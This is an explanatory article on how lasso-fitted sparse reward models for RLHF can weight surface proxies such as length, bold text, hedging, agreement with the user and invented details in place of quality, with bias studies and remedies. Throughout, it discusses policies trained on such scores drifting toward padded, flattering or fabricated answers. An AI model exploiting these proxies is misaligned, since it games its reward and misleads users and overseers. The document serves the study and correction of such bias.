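# How sparse reward estimators keep surface features such as length in place of quality

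## Reward models, sparsity and surface proxies

A reward model is software that scores responses, and its scores are meant to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train AI chat systems where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025) describes the wider method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

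A sparse reward estimator is a reward model in which only a few features have non-zero weight. A feature is any number computed from a response, such as its word count or a grade for accuracy. People can read and check a short list of weights, and a short list takes less data to estimate. But some features are correlated. Longer answers are often better, so a fitting procedure that selects only a few features may keep length and drop direct measures of quality. A language model trained on the resulting scores will then write longer answers that may not be better.

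### From preference pairs to a score

The data are preference pairs, each with one prompt, two responses and a label marking the response an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend on the gap between their scores $r$:

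$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means choosing $r$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

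The formula uses only the differences between scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that one can add any function of the prompt to the score without changing any predicted preference. A score of 3.1 therefore means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that a reward model is a proxy learned from comparisons and gives no absolute measurement.

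Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j \phi_j(x,y)$. The gap between two responses is then $\sum_j w_j \Delta_j$, where the feature difference $\Delta_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for one response minus its value for the other. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model becomes logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, with the feature differences as inputs. Statisticians developed this approach long before language models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall (1973) with the linear features and Bockenholt (1988) with the logistic regression.

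The linear case resembles how reward models are built in practice. A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by a small linear one that outputs a single number. If all the layers below it are frozen, the network's internal activations are the features and the last layer holds the weights. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, giving 2,048 features.

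Because the model works with differences between two responses, anything that is the same for both, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the prompt usually still matters because it changes what counts as good; a summary, for example, should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A linear model can express this only if someone supplies a feature that combines conciseness with the type of task.

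Someone asks for the capital of Australia. One answer says "Canberra" in a ten-word sentence. Another also says "Canberra" but adds 200 words about things the person did not ask. Both are correct, so a reward model with weights on accuracy and length can separate them only by length. If the weight on length is 0.01 per word, the longer answer scores 2 points higher, and the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time.

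### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. If all N answers about Canberra are correct, the reward model above picks the longest.

The other main use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model (called the policy in this setting). Developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

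$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

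The policy that solves this problem multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With the gap of 2 from the Canberra example and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the padded answer against the short one rise about 55-fold. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it does not distinguish a move towards padding from a move towards accuracy. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes the result as longer, more formatted and more confident responses with no change in true preference.

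### The lasso and its exact zeros

Yao and colleagues give the usual argument for using only a few non-zero weights. A product or a text may have thousands of attributes, but a person choosing a smartphone mostly looks at price, camera and interface. If only $k$ of $d$ features matter, the best achievable estimation error falls from the order of $d/n$ to the order of $(k/n)\log(d/k)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. This reduction is large when $d$ is in the thousands, and it is useful when pairs are expensive to collect.

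The standard tool is the lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced for ordinary regression. It adds a charge for the sum of the absolute weights. For preference pairs, the lasso objective is

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j \Delta_{ij}\Big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of the chosen response minus feature $j$ of the rejected one in pair $i$. The penalty level $\lambda$ sets how strongly the lasso pushes weights to zero. (Yao and colleagues write $\beta$ for it; it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of reinforcement learning.) With 800 pairs, their estimator gave non-zero weight to about 4.5% of the 2,048 features, or roughly 90 of them.

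The lasso sets some weights to exactly zero because it penalizes their absolute values. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds $0.01\lambda$ to the penalty, the same as raising it from 5 to 5.01. A feature therefore gets a non-zero weight only if the first small move away from zero improves the fit by more than $\lambda$ per unit of weight. Ridge regression, the older alternative, penalizes squared weights. This adds very little penalty near zero, so almost every feature keeps a small weight. Tibshirani shows that, for uncorrelated features on a common scale, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero, while ridge multiplies every weight by the same factor. For example, with weights of 3, 1 and 0.2, a lasso shift of 0.5 leaves 2.5, 0.5 and 0, while ridge could halve them to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

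When a reward model is fitted to preference pairs and all weights are still zero, adding a little weight to a feature improves the fit at a rate of half that feature's average chosen-minus-rejected difference. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity, up to a constant, for the first training step of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. So if all features are on a common scale and $\lambda$ is lowered from a very high value, the first feature to enter is the one on which chosen and rejected responses differ most on average, regardless of what it measures.

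A sparse reward estimator has few non-zero weights, regardless of when its score arrives. Sparse rewards, in reinforcement learning, are rewards that arrive rarely. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) calls rewards sparse if the share of possible steps in a task that earn more than the baseline reward is above zero but very small. RLHF usually has sparse rewards in this sense too, since the score comes only at the end of a response, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

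### Quality attributes, surface proxies and three causes

A quality attribute is a property the reward is meant to track, such as accuracy or completeness. A surface proxy is an easily measured property, such as length or bold text, that correlates with quality but that the reward is not meant to track. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction between "causal" attributes like factuality and "spurious" ones like length and formatting, and assumes that the true reward depends only on the causal ones.

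A reward model can learn to ignore a surface feature such as length even when the feature correlates strongly with quality. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge on quality alone, and the model's features include an exact measure of quality. Among pairs with the same difference in quality, length then doesn't help predict the label. With few pairs length may pick up some weight by accident, but with enough pairs plain logistic regression gives it a weight of zero, however strong the correlation, unless it is perfect. If two features always move together, no amount of data can separate them, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note. This case is an exception to the main theorem of Moya and colleagues, which holds that a spurious feature's weight will "generically" be non-zero if the feature correlates with a causal one or differs on average between chosen and rejected responses.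 Here the two terms in the theorem's formula cancel. For a proxy to keep its weight as pairs are added, something else has to go wrong, and there are three main candidates.

**In cause A, annotators reward the proxy itself.** Shown the two Canberra answers, they pick the long one more than half the time. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that enter through human labellers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that length sways human judgments. The weight on length is then a correct estimate of what annotators did, and more data of the same kind only makes it more precise. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature while holding quality fixed leaves preferences unchanged, which rules this case out. But their example of how such features arise is that annotators prefer longer responses at equal quality, which violates the assumption.

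**In cause B, the penalty selects the proxy even though quality is among the features.** Suppose labels depend on two uncorrelated attributes, accuracy and completeness, each with a true weight of 1. Length has no effect on the labels but has a correlation of 0.6 with each attribute. Put all three on a common scale, and replace the logistic loss with half the mean squared error to make the sums easy to do by hand. Starting from zero, weight on either accuracy or completeness improves the fit at a rate of 1. Weight on length improves it at a rate of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because length carries part of both. A small weight on length therefore improves the fit more than the same total weight split between the two quality attributes. For any $\lambda$ from 0.7 up to 1.2, the lasso keeps length alone and sets both quality attributes to zero. Below 0.7, accuracy and completeness come in, but length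 keeps some weight until $\lambda$ reaches zero. This happens even with perfect measurements, unbiased annotators and unlimited data.

**Cause C is that quality is missing from the features or measured noisily, so the proxy stands in for it.** Suppose labels depend only on accuracy, but the only measure of accuracy is an automatic grade whose error has the same variance as accuracy. Length again has a correlation of 0.6 with true accuracy. The best linear prediction of accuracy then puts a weight of about 0.39 on the grade and 0.37 on length. The weight on length would be zero if the grade were perfect and 0.6 if there were no grade. This calculation includes no penalty, so tuning $\lambda$ cannot fix the problem. Length helps predict the labels because it contains information about accuracy that the grade has lost.

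All three causes produce a positive weight on length, and real data may well mix them. The Canberra pair can partly distinguish them. If the two answers are equally good, annotators who judge on quality alone will split evenly between them, so a clear majority for the long one points to cause A. An even split leaves B and C as possible causes.

Which remedy can help depends on the cause. Under A, no statistical method can infer from the labels alone that length should not count, so someone has to decide that and change the labels, the data or the score to match. Under B, the data contain what is needed to prefer accuracy and completeness, and a better penalty or selection rule may recover them. Under C, someone has to measure quality better or accept that removing length also removes information about quality.

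## Which surface features reward models are known to favour

Length is the most studied surface proxy, but anyone fitting a sparse reward estimator has to decide which others to measure. If annotators like bold text and the feature list omits it, the estimator assigns its effect to whichever listed features correlate with it, perhaps length or completeness. Most of the evidence about what to list comes from full-size reward models built on language models. A small linear estimator fitted to the same preference pairs may learn the same biases, so they are reasonable candidates to measure, but evidence from the large models doesn't establish that the small one has them.

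### Three ways to measure a bias

The simplest measurement is raw correlation. A researcher scores many responses and checks whether the scores rise with length. But better answers are often longer, so a reward model that tracks quality alone will show a correlation too. The correlation can even hide a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a reward model's score is $aQ + bL$, where $Q$ is quality and $L$ is length, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The correlation between score and length is then

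$$\operatorname{corr}(r, L) = \frac{a\rho + b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\rho}}$$

With $a = 1$, $b = -0.2$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the model penalises length, yet its scores correlate with length at +0.45.

Researchers can solve this by holding quality fixed, if they can measure it. They either compare responses that are equally good or include a measure of quality alongside length in a regression. For the model above, the regression returns the true coefficient on length, −0.2. If the measure is the noisy grade from cause C, whose error varies as much as accuracy does, the regression gives about +0.17, which again has the wrong sign. The method is therefore most reliable on questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics.

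The third method uses paired edits. A person or, more often, another language model rewrites a response to change only one surface feature, and the researcher compares the scores of the two versions. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a bias as the average score difference over many prompts. In practice, a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore rewrite each response to add the feature, rewrite the result to remove it, and compare the two rewrites, so that both contain the other changes the rewriter tends to make. Wang and colleagues use three rewriting models from different companies.

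A paired edit can show that a feature changes the reward score, but someone still has to judge the pairs to show that it shouldn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, while Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also matters whether a study reports the size of the score gap or only how often the edited response wins. If an edit increases one feature and changes nothing else, a linear reward model with any positive weight on that feature will score the edited response higher every time.

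### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) made length bias widely known. This early study found strong raw correlations between reward and length, which *Reward Bias Substitution* gives as 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on three preference datasets.

Newer reward models behave differently once correctness is held fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four strong recent reward models and an older one from 2023, built on the DeBERTa language model. For each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they took a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. The table shows these results beside the raw correlations on RewardBench2,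 a general test set for reward models.

| Reward model | Raw correlation with length | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The raw correlation between length and reward is positive for all five reward models, but only DeBERTa rewards padding. Padding the correct answer lowers the other four models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers having overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for verbose answers.

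The two measurements come from different prompts, so some of the contrast could be real. A model might reward length in conversation and penalise it in mathematics. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows another problem with raw correlation by calculating it in two ways on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Over the same five models, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value with all prompts pooled. Among responses to the same prompt it averaged 0.10, and for the AllenAI model it was slightly negative. Pooling mixes in differences between prompts, which cancel out when responses to the same prompt are compared. The within-prompt figure is therefore the relevant one for best-of-N selection and for fitting preference pairs.

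Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models, including an earlier generation of Skywork models, on padded answers to ordinary user questions. The models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time. The sign of the length bias therefore depends on the model, its training data and probably the task. An estimator that allows only positive weights on length would miss any bias towards shorter answers.

### Formatting

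The standard early study of formatting is *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) by Zhang and colleagues. According to Wang and colleagues, the reward model it examined heavily favoured bold text and gave lower scores to exclamation marks and emojis. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with paired edits on Skywork-V2-8B, the same model as Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above. Across 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised the score. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, lists also raised it strongly. Here too, a linear estimator needs a feature that accounts for the type of request.

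The human judgements collected by Bharadwaj and colleagues show that a strong preference need not be an error. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, more often than they chose the padded version, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, since people usually liked the lists too. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. They may have been rewarding the proxy itself (cause A), or the lists may have been easier to read.

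Annotators chose the response with more jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training sample, yet reward models disagreed with people on over half of the edited pairs. The same was true of vague answers that make many general claims. A slight imbalance in the data was apparently enough to sway the models on pairs where little else differed. These figures are win rates, so they don't show how many points the models gave for jargon.

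RM-Bench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to set style against substance. On its easy pairs, the better response also has the more attractive length and formatting. On normal pairs the styles match, and on hard pairs the worse response has the more attractive style. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the top-ranked model in the original results scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so on hard pairs the model favoured the worse response with the more attractive style slightly more often than not.

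Making a reward model larger helps only a little. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 96.6% on the older RewardBench test. On RM-Bench, its score fell from 92.8% on easy pairs to 52.4% on hard ones.

They also split RewardBench by whether the preferred response had more or less of each surface feature. A small model called GRM scored 89.9% when the preferred response was longer and 89.3% when it was shorter, which looks like no length bias. On RM-Bench, the same model dropped from 86.7% to 45.7%. The results probably differ because RewardBench does not match its pairs for difficulty, so pairs where the better response is shorter may contain more obvious mistakes. RM-Bench changes length and formatting together, so its headline scores don't show which of the two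 caused the drop.

### Confidence, agreement, answer order and model style

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond to expressed confidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the front of an answer. They accept that a hedged correct answer may score a little below an unhedged correct one, as long as it still scores above any wrong answer. Often it didn't, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer carried the hedge. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Between two wrong answers, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. The AllenAI model was an exception on one of the four datasets, where it scored hedged wrong answers above unhedged wrong ones 62.6% of the time.

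Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. To measure it, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions where the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion, which separates sycophancy from mistakes the model would have made anyway. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate at which models favoured it ranged from 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa).

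People share this bias to some extent. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, reward models favoured agreeable responses about as often as human judges did, which was about 50% of the time. Language models used directly as judges favoured them roughly 75–85% of the time. Preference labels from a language model are therefore likely to favour sycophancy more than labels from human annotators would.

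When a prompt lists options, reward models can favour one because of its position. With the options written as running text, DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 37 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference was 24 points on the same questions and zero on BigBench, a broader set of tasks. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

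Evidence that reward models prefer the writing styles of particular language models is weaker. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some individual models. Comparing with a panel removes the effect of text that is probable under every model, but it does not control for quality, so the same correlation would appear if one family of models wrote better answers.

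### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All the studies described so far began with a feature that someone already suspected. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model look for candidates. For each of 20 topics, it read sampled responses with their scores and proposed attributes that seemed more common in high-scoring ones. The researchers then tested each attribute with paired edits and kept those that the reward model favoured and the judge did not. A language model wrote variations on the attributes they kept, and the cycle repeated. On prompts held back for a final test, 10 of 17 candidates met both conditions.

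The strangest feature was triple spaces between words, which the search found by accident. One sampled response contained a typing error, so the first proposal was spelling mistakes, but Skywork-V2-8B penalised those. Variations on that proposal led to repeated words, which the model also penalised, and then to extra spacing, which it rewarded.

On questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured responses with a brief quotation attributed to a named official. The researchers suspected that it favoured invented details in general, so they tested other kinds as well. Invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version containing them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap means that version should be preferred about 93% of the time.

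The search can miss biases in two ways. First, it can easily overlook a feature that almost every response has, or almost none. In a test with biases that the researchers had planted, the language model found them most reliably when a good share of the samples had the attribute and a good share did not. Second, an attribute counts as a bias only if the judge disfavours it, so the search misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. This is a serious gap for agreeableness and vagueness, which language-model judges strongly favoured in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Even a confirmed bias may not matter in training. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never produce triple spaces and so never learn that they raise the reward.

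Other methods also start from the scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, then condensed the explanations into six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a human-readable rubric. For developers of sparse estimators, such tools are mainly useful for suggesting features to compute and test.

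### How the features overlap

Surface features correlate with one another as well as with quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* measured the link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). Without the adjustment for prompts, the gap was 73.3 characters.

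The result depends on how sycophancy is measured. The same models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on whether the poster was at fault showed no reliable link with length. This is less surprising given that the verdicts came from a different query than the responses whose length the researchers counted. The study is observational and covers one kind of prompt. In other work that points the opposite way, Beigi and colleagues (2026), cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other.

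A weight on length can stand for another feature that correlates with length. Suppose annotators mark down responses that excuse bad behaviour, and the feature list has no measure of agreement. If those responses tend to be shorter, length gets a positive weight on prompts that invite such responses. Length can also correlate with confidence, because language models sometimes hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, which makes their longer answers less confident and less accurate. These correlations are one reason why correcting for length can push a policy towards another bias.

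Some of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that reward rises with length when the extra words carry information, and Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Reward Bias Substitution* cites both results in its survey of evidence. They suggest that a straight-line weight on length fits badly for either short or long responses, and that a capped or logarithmic measure might work better.

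### Features to measure

Counting is enough for most of the formatting features below. The others need a language model's rating, which brings in that model's own biases.

| Feature | How to compute it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters or tokens | Fein and colleagues: an older model rewards padding, four newer ones penalise it |
| Bold text | Number of bold markers | Wang and colleagues: raises the score across varied prompts |
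| Lists | Whether the response has a bulleted or numbered list | Bharadwaj and colleagues: strongly favoured, largely in line with human judges |
| Paragraphs | Number of paragraph breaks | Shinoda and colleagues: one model 18 points more accurate when the preferred response has more |
| Exclamation marks | Number of exclamation marks | Shinoda and colleagues: a 20-point gap of the same kind, though Zhang and colleagues found a dislike of them |
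| Word overlap with the prompt | Share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt | Shinoda and colleagues: small gaps, in different directions for different models |
| Jargon and vagueness | Language model's rating of each | Bharadwaj and colleagues: reward models disagree with people on over half of edited pairs |
| Expressed confidence | Language model's rating of uncertainty from 1 to 10 | Fein and colleagues: hedging a correct answer costs 22.6 points of accuracy |
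| Agreement with the user | Language model's label for whether the response endorses the user's view | Fein and colleagues: wrong suggestions favoured in 24–63% of cases |
| Answer order | Position of the chosen option in the prompt | Fein and colleagues: gaps of 0 to 37 points between first and last |
| Model style | Log-probability per byte under one language model, minus the median of several others | Fein and colleagues: raw correlations of about 0.1, with quality not held fixed |
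| Extra spacing | Number of places with two or more spaces in a row | Wang and colleagues: triple spaces raise the score on some topics |
| Invented details | Language model's check of quotations and specific claims | Wang and colleagues: worth 2.52 points on questions about made-up events |

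## Choosing the features and the penalty

The features in the table above all have names, so a reward model that uses them is a short list of named weights. Many developers instead apply the penalty to a language model's internal activations, either directly or after a second network has split them into more readable pieces. This choice determines how much the penalty can help and whether anyone would notice if it kept length and dropped quality.

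### Named attributes

If the features are named attributes, readers can see when the estimator has kept length instead of quality, and object. The table of weights might show 0.4 for "length" and 0 for "accuracy". But the names can still be misleading. If a language model grades completeness and tends to give long answers high grades, some of the weight on "completeness" is really a weight on length. A high correlation between a grade and length across the preference pairs is an early sign of this problem.

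A short list of attributes barely needs a penalty. Without one, the estimation error is of the order of $d/n$, which is 0.004 for $d = 13$ attributes and $n = 3{,}200$ pairs. Setting some weights to zero can't reduce that by much, and the penalty may itself select length (cause B). Someone with a dozen attributes and a few thousand pairs can use plain logistic regression and print every weight. Length may still get a weight because annotators reward it (cause A) or because the accuracy grades are noisy (cause C).

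### The coordinates of a model's last layer

When Yao and colleagues froze a language model and fitted only its last layer, the features were 2,048 unnamed activations, so the result was a list of entries such as "coordinate 417: 0.03". Training a language model doesn't require any one coordinate to stand for length. Hundreds of them may carry a little information about it, and the score rises with length whenever the nonzero weights together point partly in that direction. Researchers can't see this by reading the weights, so they have to score responses and use regressions or paired edits, as they would for a model with no zero weights.

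Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. If an estimator puts a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on another, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the weights to 0.71 on each, with the same scores. The lasso penalty rises from 1 to 1.41, while the ridge penalty stays the same. With 2,048 coordinates, a rotation can raise the lasso penalty up to 45-fold. A lasso on raw activations therefore works best if the model's axes line up with what people care about.

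### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each number is the activation of one feature, and researchers hope that each feature will have one recognisable meaning, such as offensive language. If length had its own feature, a weight on it would be as easy to see as in a table of named attributes.

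In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM around a sparse autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, attached its encoder halfway up a Llama 3 model and discarded the layers above. A linear head adds up the encoder's features to give the score. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the encoder produces about 49,000 features, of which only 144 are active for any one response.

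SARM has sparse activations, but its head has no penalty, so all 49,000 weights can differ from zero. Each score uses only 144 features, which makes its explanation fairly short, but the next response may use a different 144. Someone looking for a length feature would therefore have to search all 49,000. A lasso penalty on the head could reduce that number, but it could also keep a length feature and drop a quality feature, as it can with named attributes.

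The labels need checking too. GPT-4o wrote them from text that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", but one of its three printed examples is a stock closing line inviting further questions. Another, labelled calculations and programming, activates on a sentence that introduces a boxed final answer. Both features may partly reward the form of a response. Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the training method does not guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

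In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to choose features, but did not use its sparse activations to score responses. They compared how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected responses, and kept the 128 features with the largest gap towards preferred responses and the 128 with the largest gap towards rejected ones. For each response, they measured how far the original activations point along each of the 256 features' directions. A small neural network turns these measurements into a score. Its inputs are generally all non-zero, and because it has a hidden layer, no single weight shows how much a feature affects the score.

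SparseRM's selection rule resembles the first step of the lasso, which picks the feature with the largest average difference between chosen and rejected responses. In later steps, the lasso accounts for the features it has already selected, whereas SparseRM ranks every feature separately. If preferred responses tend to be longer, SparseRM can therefore select features that track length even when other features already explain the preference.

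Surface features appear in autoencoders. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post about a 7-billion-parameter reward model, describes features for web addresses, repeated text and the exchange "Thank you. No problem!" Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. But removing the five strongest web-address features left part of the penalty on web addresses unexplained. A single clearly labelled feature may therefore account for only part of a bias.

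One remedy is to reserve a feature for length. *BiasReducer* (2026) observes that sparsity alone does not determine which feature represents which attribute, so it trains one feature to track length differences between responses. It uses lengthened and shortened rewrites to establish which direction means "longer". *SteerRM* (2026) uses similar rewrites to find formatting features, which it suppresses when the reward model scores a response.

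### Putting features on a common scale

The lasso penalises the size of a weight, which depends on the feature's unit of measurement. A feature with large numerical values needs only a small weight, so the lasso penalises it less. Suppose chosen responses are on average 20 words longer than rejected ones and score 0.3 higher on an accuracy grade from 0 to 1. Raising a weight from zero initially improves the fit at a rate of half the average difference, which is 10 for length and 0.15 for accuracy. As $\lambda$ falls, length therefore enters the model long before accuracy. If someone measures length in thousands of words instead, its rate drops to 0.01 and accuracy enters first, even though the responses and labels are the same.

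To keep a feature's units from affecting when it enters the model, developers standardise the features by dividing each feature difference by its typical size (its root mean square). If typical differences are 100 words and 0.5 grade points, the rates become 0.1 for length and 0.3 for accuracy, so accuracy enters first. The typical size should come from differences within pairs, because variation between prompts cancels out. Developers should not subtract the average from the chosen-minus-rejected differences, because that average is the signal, and without it every feature's rate would be zero when all weights are zero.

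One badly scaled feature can change the penalty on all the others. In the weaker of two guarantees that Yao and colleagues prove for the lasso, the recommended $\lambda$ is proportional to the largest typical difference of any feature. Measuring length in words would make $\lambda$ about 100 times as large as it would be if every feature had a typical difference of 1.

Standardising the features makes the penalty treat a typical difference in length the same as a typical difference in accuracy. A developer who knows that length is a proxy can penalise it more. In the cause B example, where length has a correlation of 0.6 with both accuracy and completeness, a penalty on length at least 1.2 times the penalty on the other two keeps length's weight at zero for every $\lambda$. This works only if someone can identify the length feature, which is a strong argument for named attributes. It doesn't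 solve cause A, where length really does predict the labels and gets a nonzero weight once $\lambda$ is low enough.

When developers train the whole language model, the features have no fixed scale. The lower layers can double an activation while the last layer halves the weight on it. This leaves the score unchanged but halves the penalty on that weight.

### How much data sparsity saves

Yao and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between the estimated and true score gaps over the pairs in the data. The table compares the best achievable rate, $k\log(d/k)/n$, with the rates of the other estimators they discuss. It includes an example in which $k = 20$ of $d = 2{,}048$ features matter and there are $n = 3{,}200$ pairs. The example figures leave out constants, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

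| Estimator | Order of the error | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $d/n$ | 0.64 | No sparsity |
| Best set of $k$ features | $k\log(d/k)/n$ | 0.029 | A search through all possible sets |
| Lasso, slow rate | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.22 | No limit on correlations |
| Lasso, fast rate | $k\log d/n$ | 0.048 | Restricted eigenvalue of at least 1/2 |

Searching for the best set of 20 features is impractical, since there are more than $10^{47}$ ways to choose them from 2,048. The lasso is quick to compute, and under the right conditions it comes close to the best possible rate. Both lasso results need $\lambda$ to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a search over penalty levels on simulated data with 100 features, the best $\lambda$ shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

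The rates are more useful as a guide to scaling than as numerical guarantees. Their constants depend on the largest possible difference between two responses' feature vectors, which Yao and colleagues treat as fixed. With 2,048 standardised features, a typical difference vector already has a length of about 45, and the constant in the bound becomes extremely large. This is probably a weakness of the proof more than of the lasso, because the proof allows for score gaps far larger than real pairs would have.

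They also tested the lasso on two preference datasets: rm-static, which has 76,300 pairs of machine-written responses, and SHP, which has human-written responses. With Llama-3.2-1B frozen and $\lambda$ set to $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, the penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%. Across the two datasets, it kept 4.2–4.5% of the weights with 800 pairs and 7.2–7.5%, or roughly 150 weights, with 3,200. The baseline was the same model without the penalty, so part of the gain could come from shrinking the weights in general. A carefully tuned ridge penalty would be a stricter baseline.

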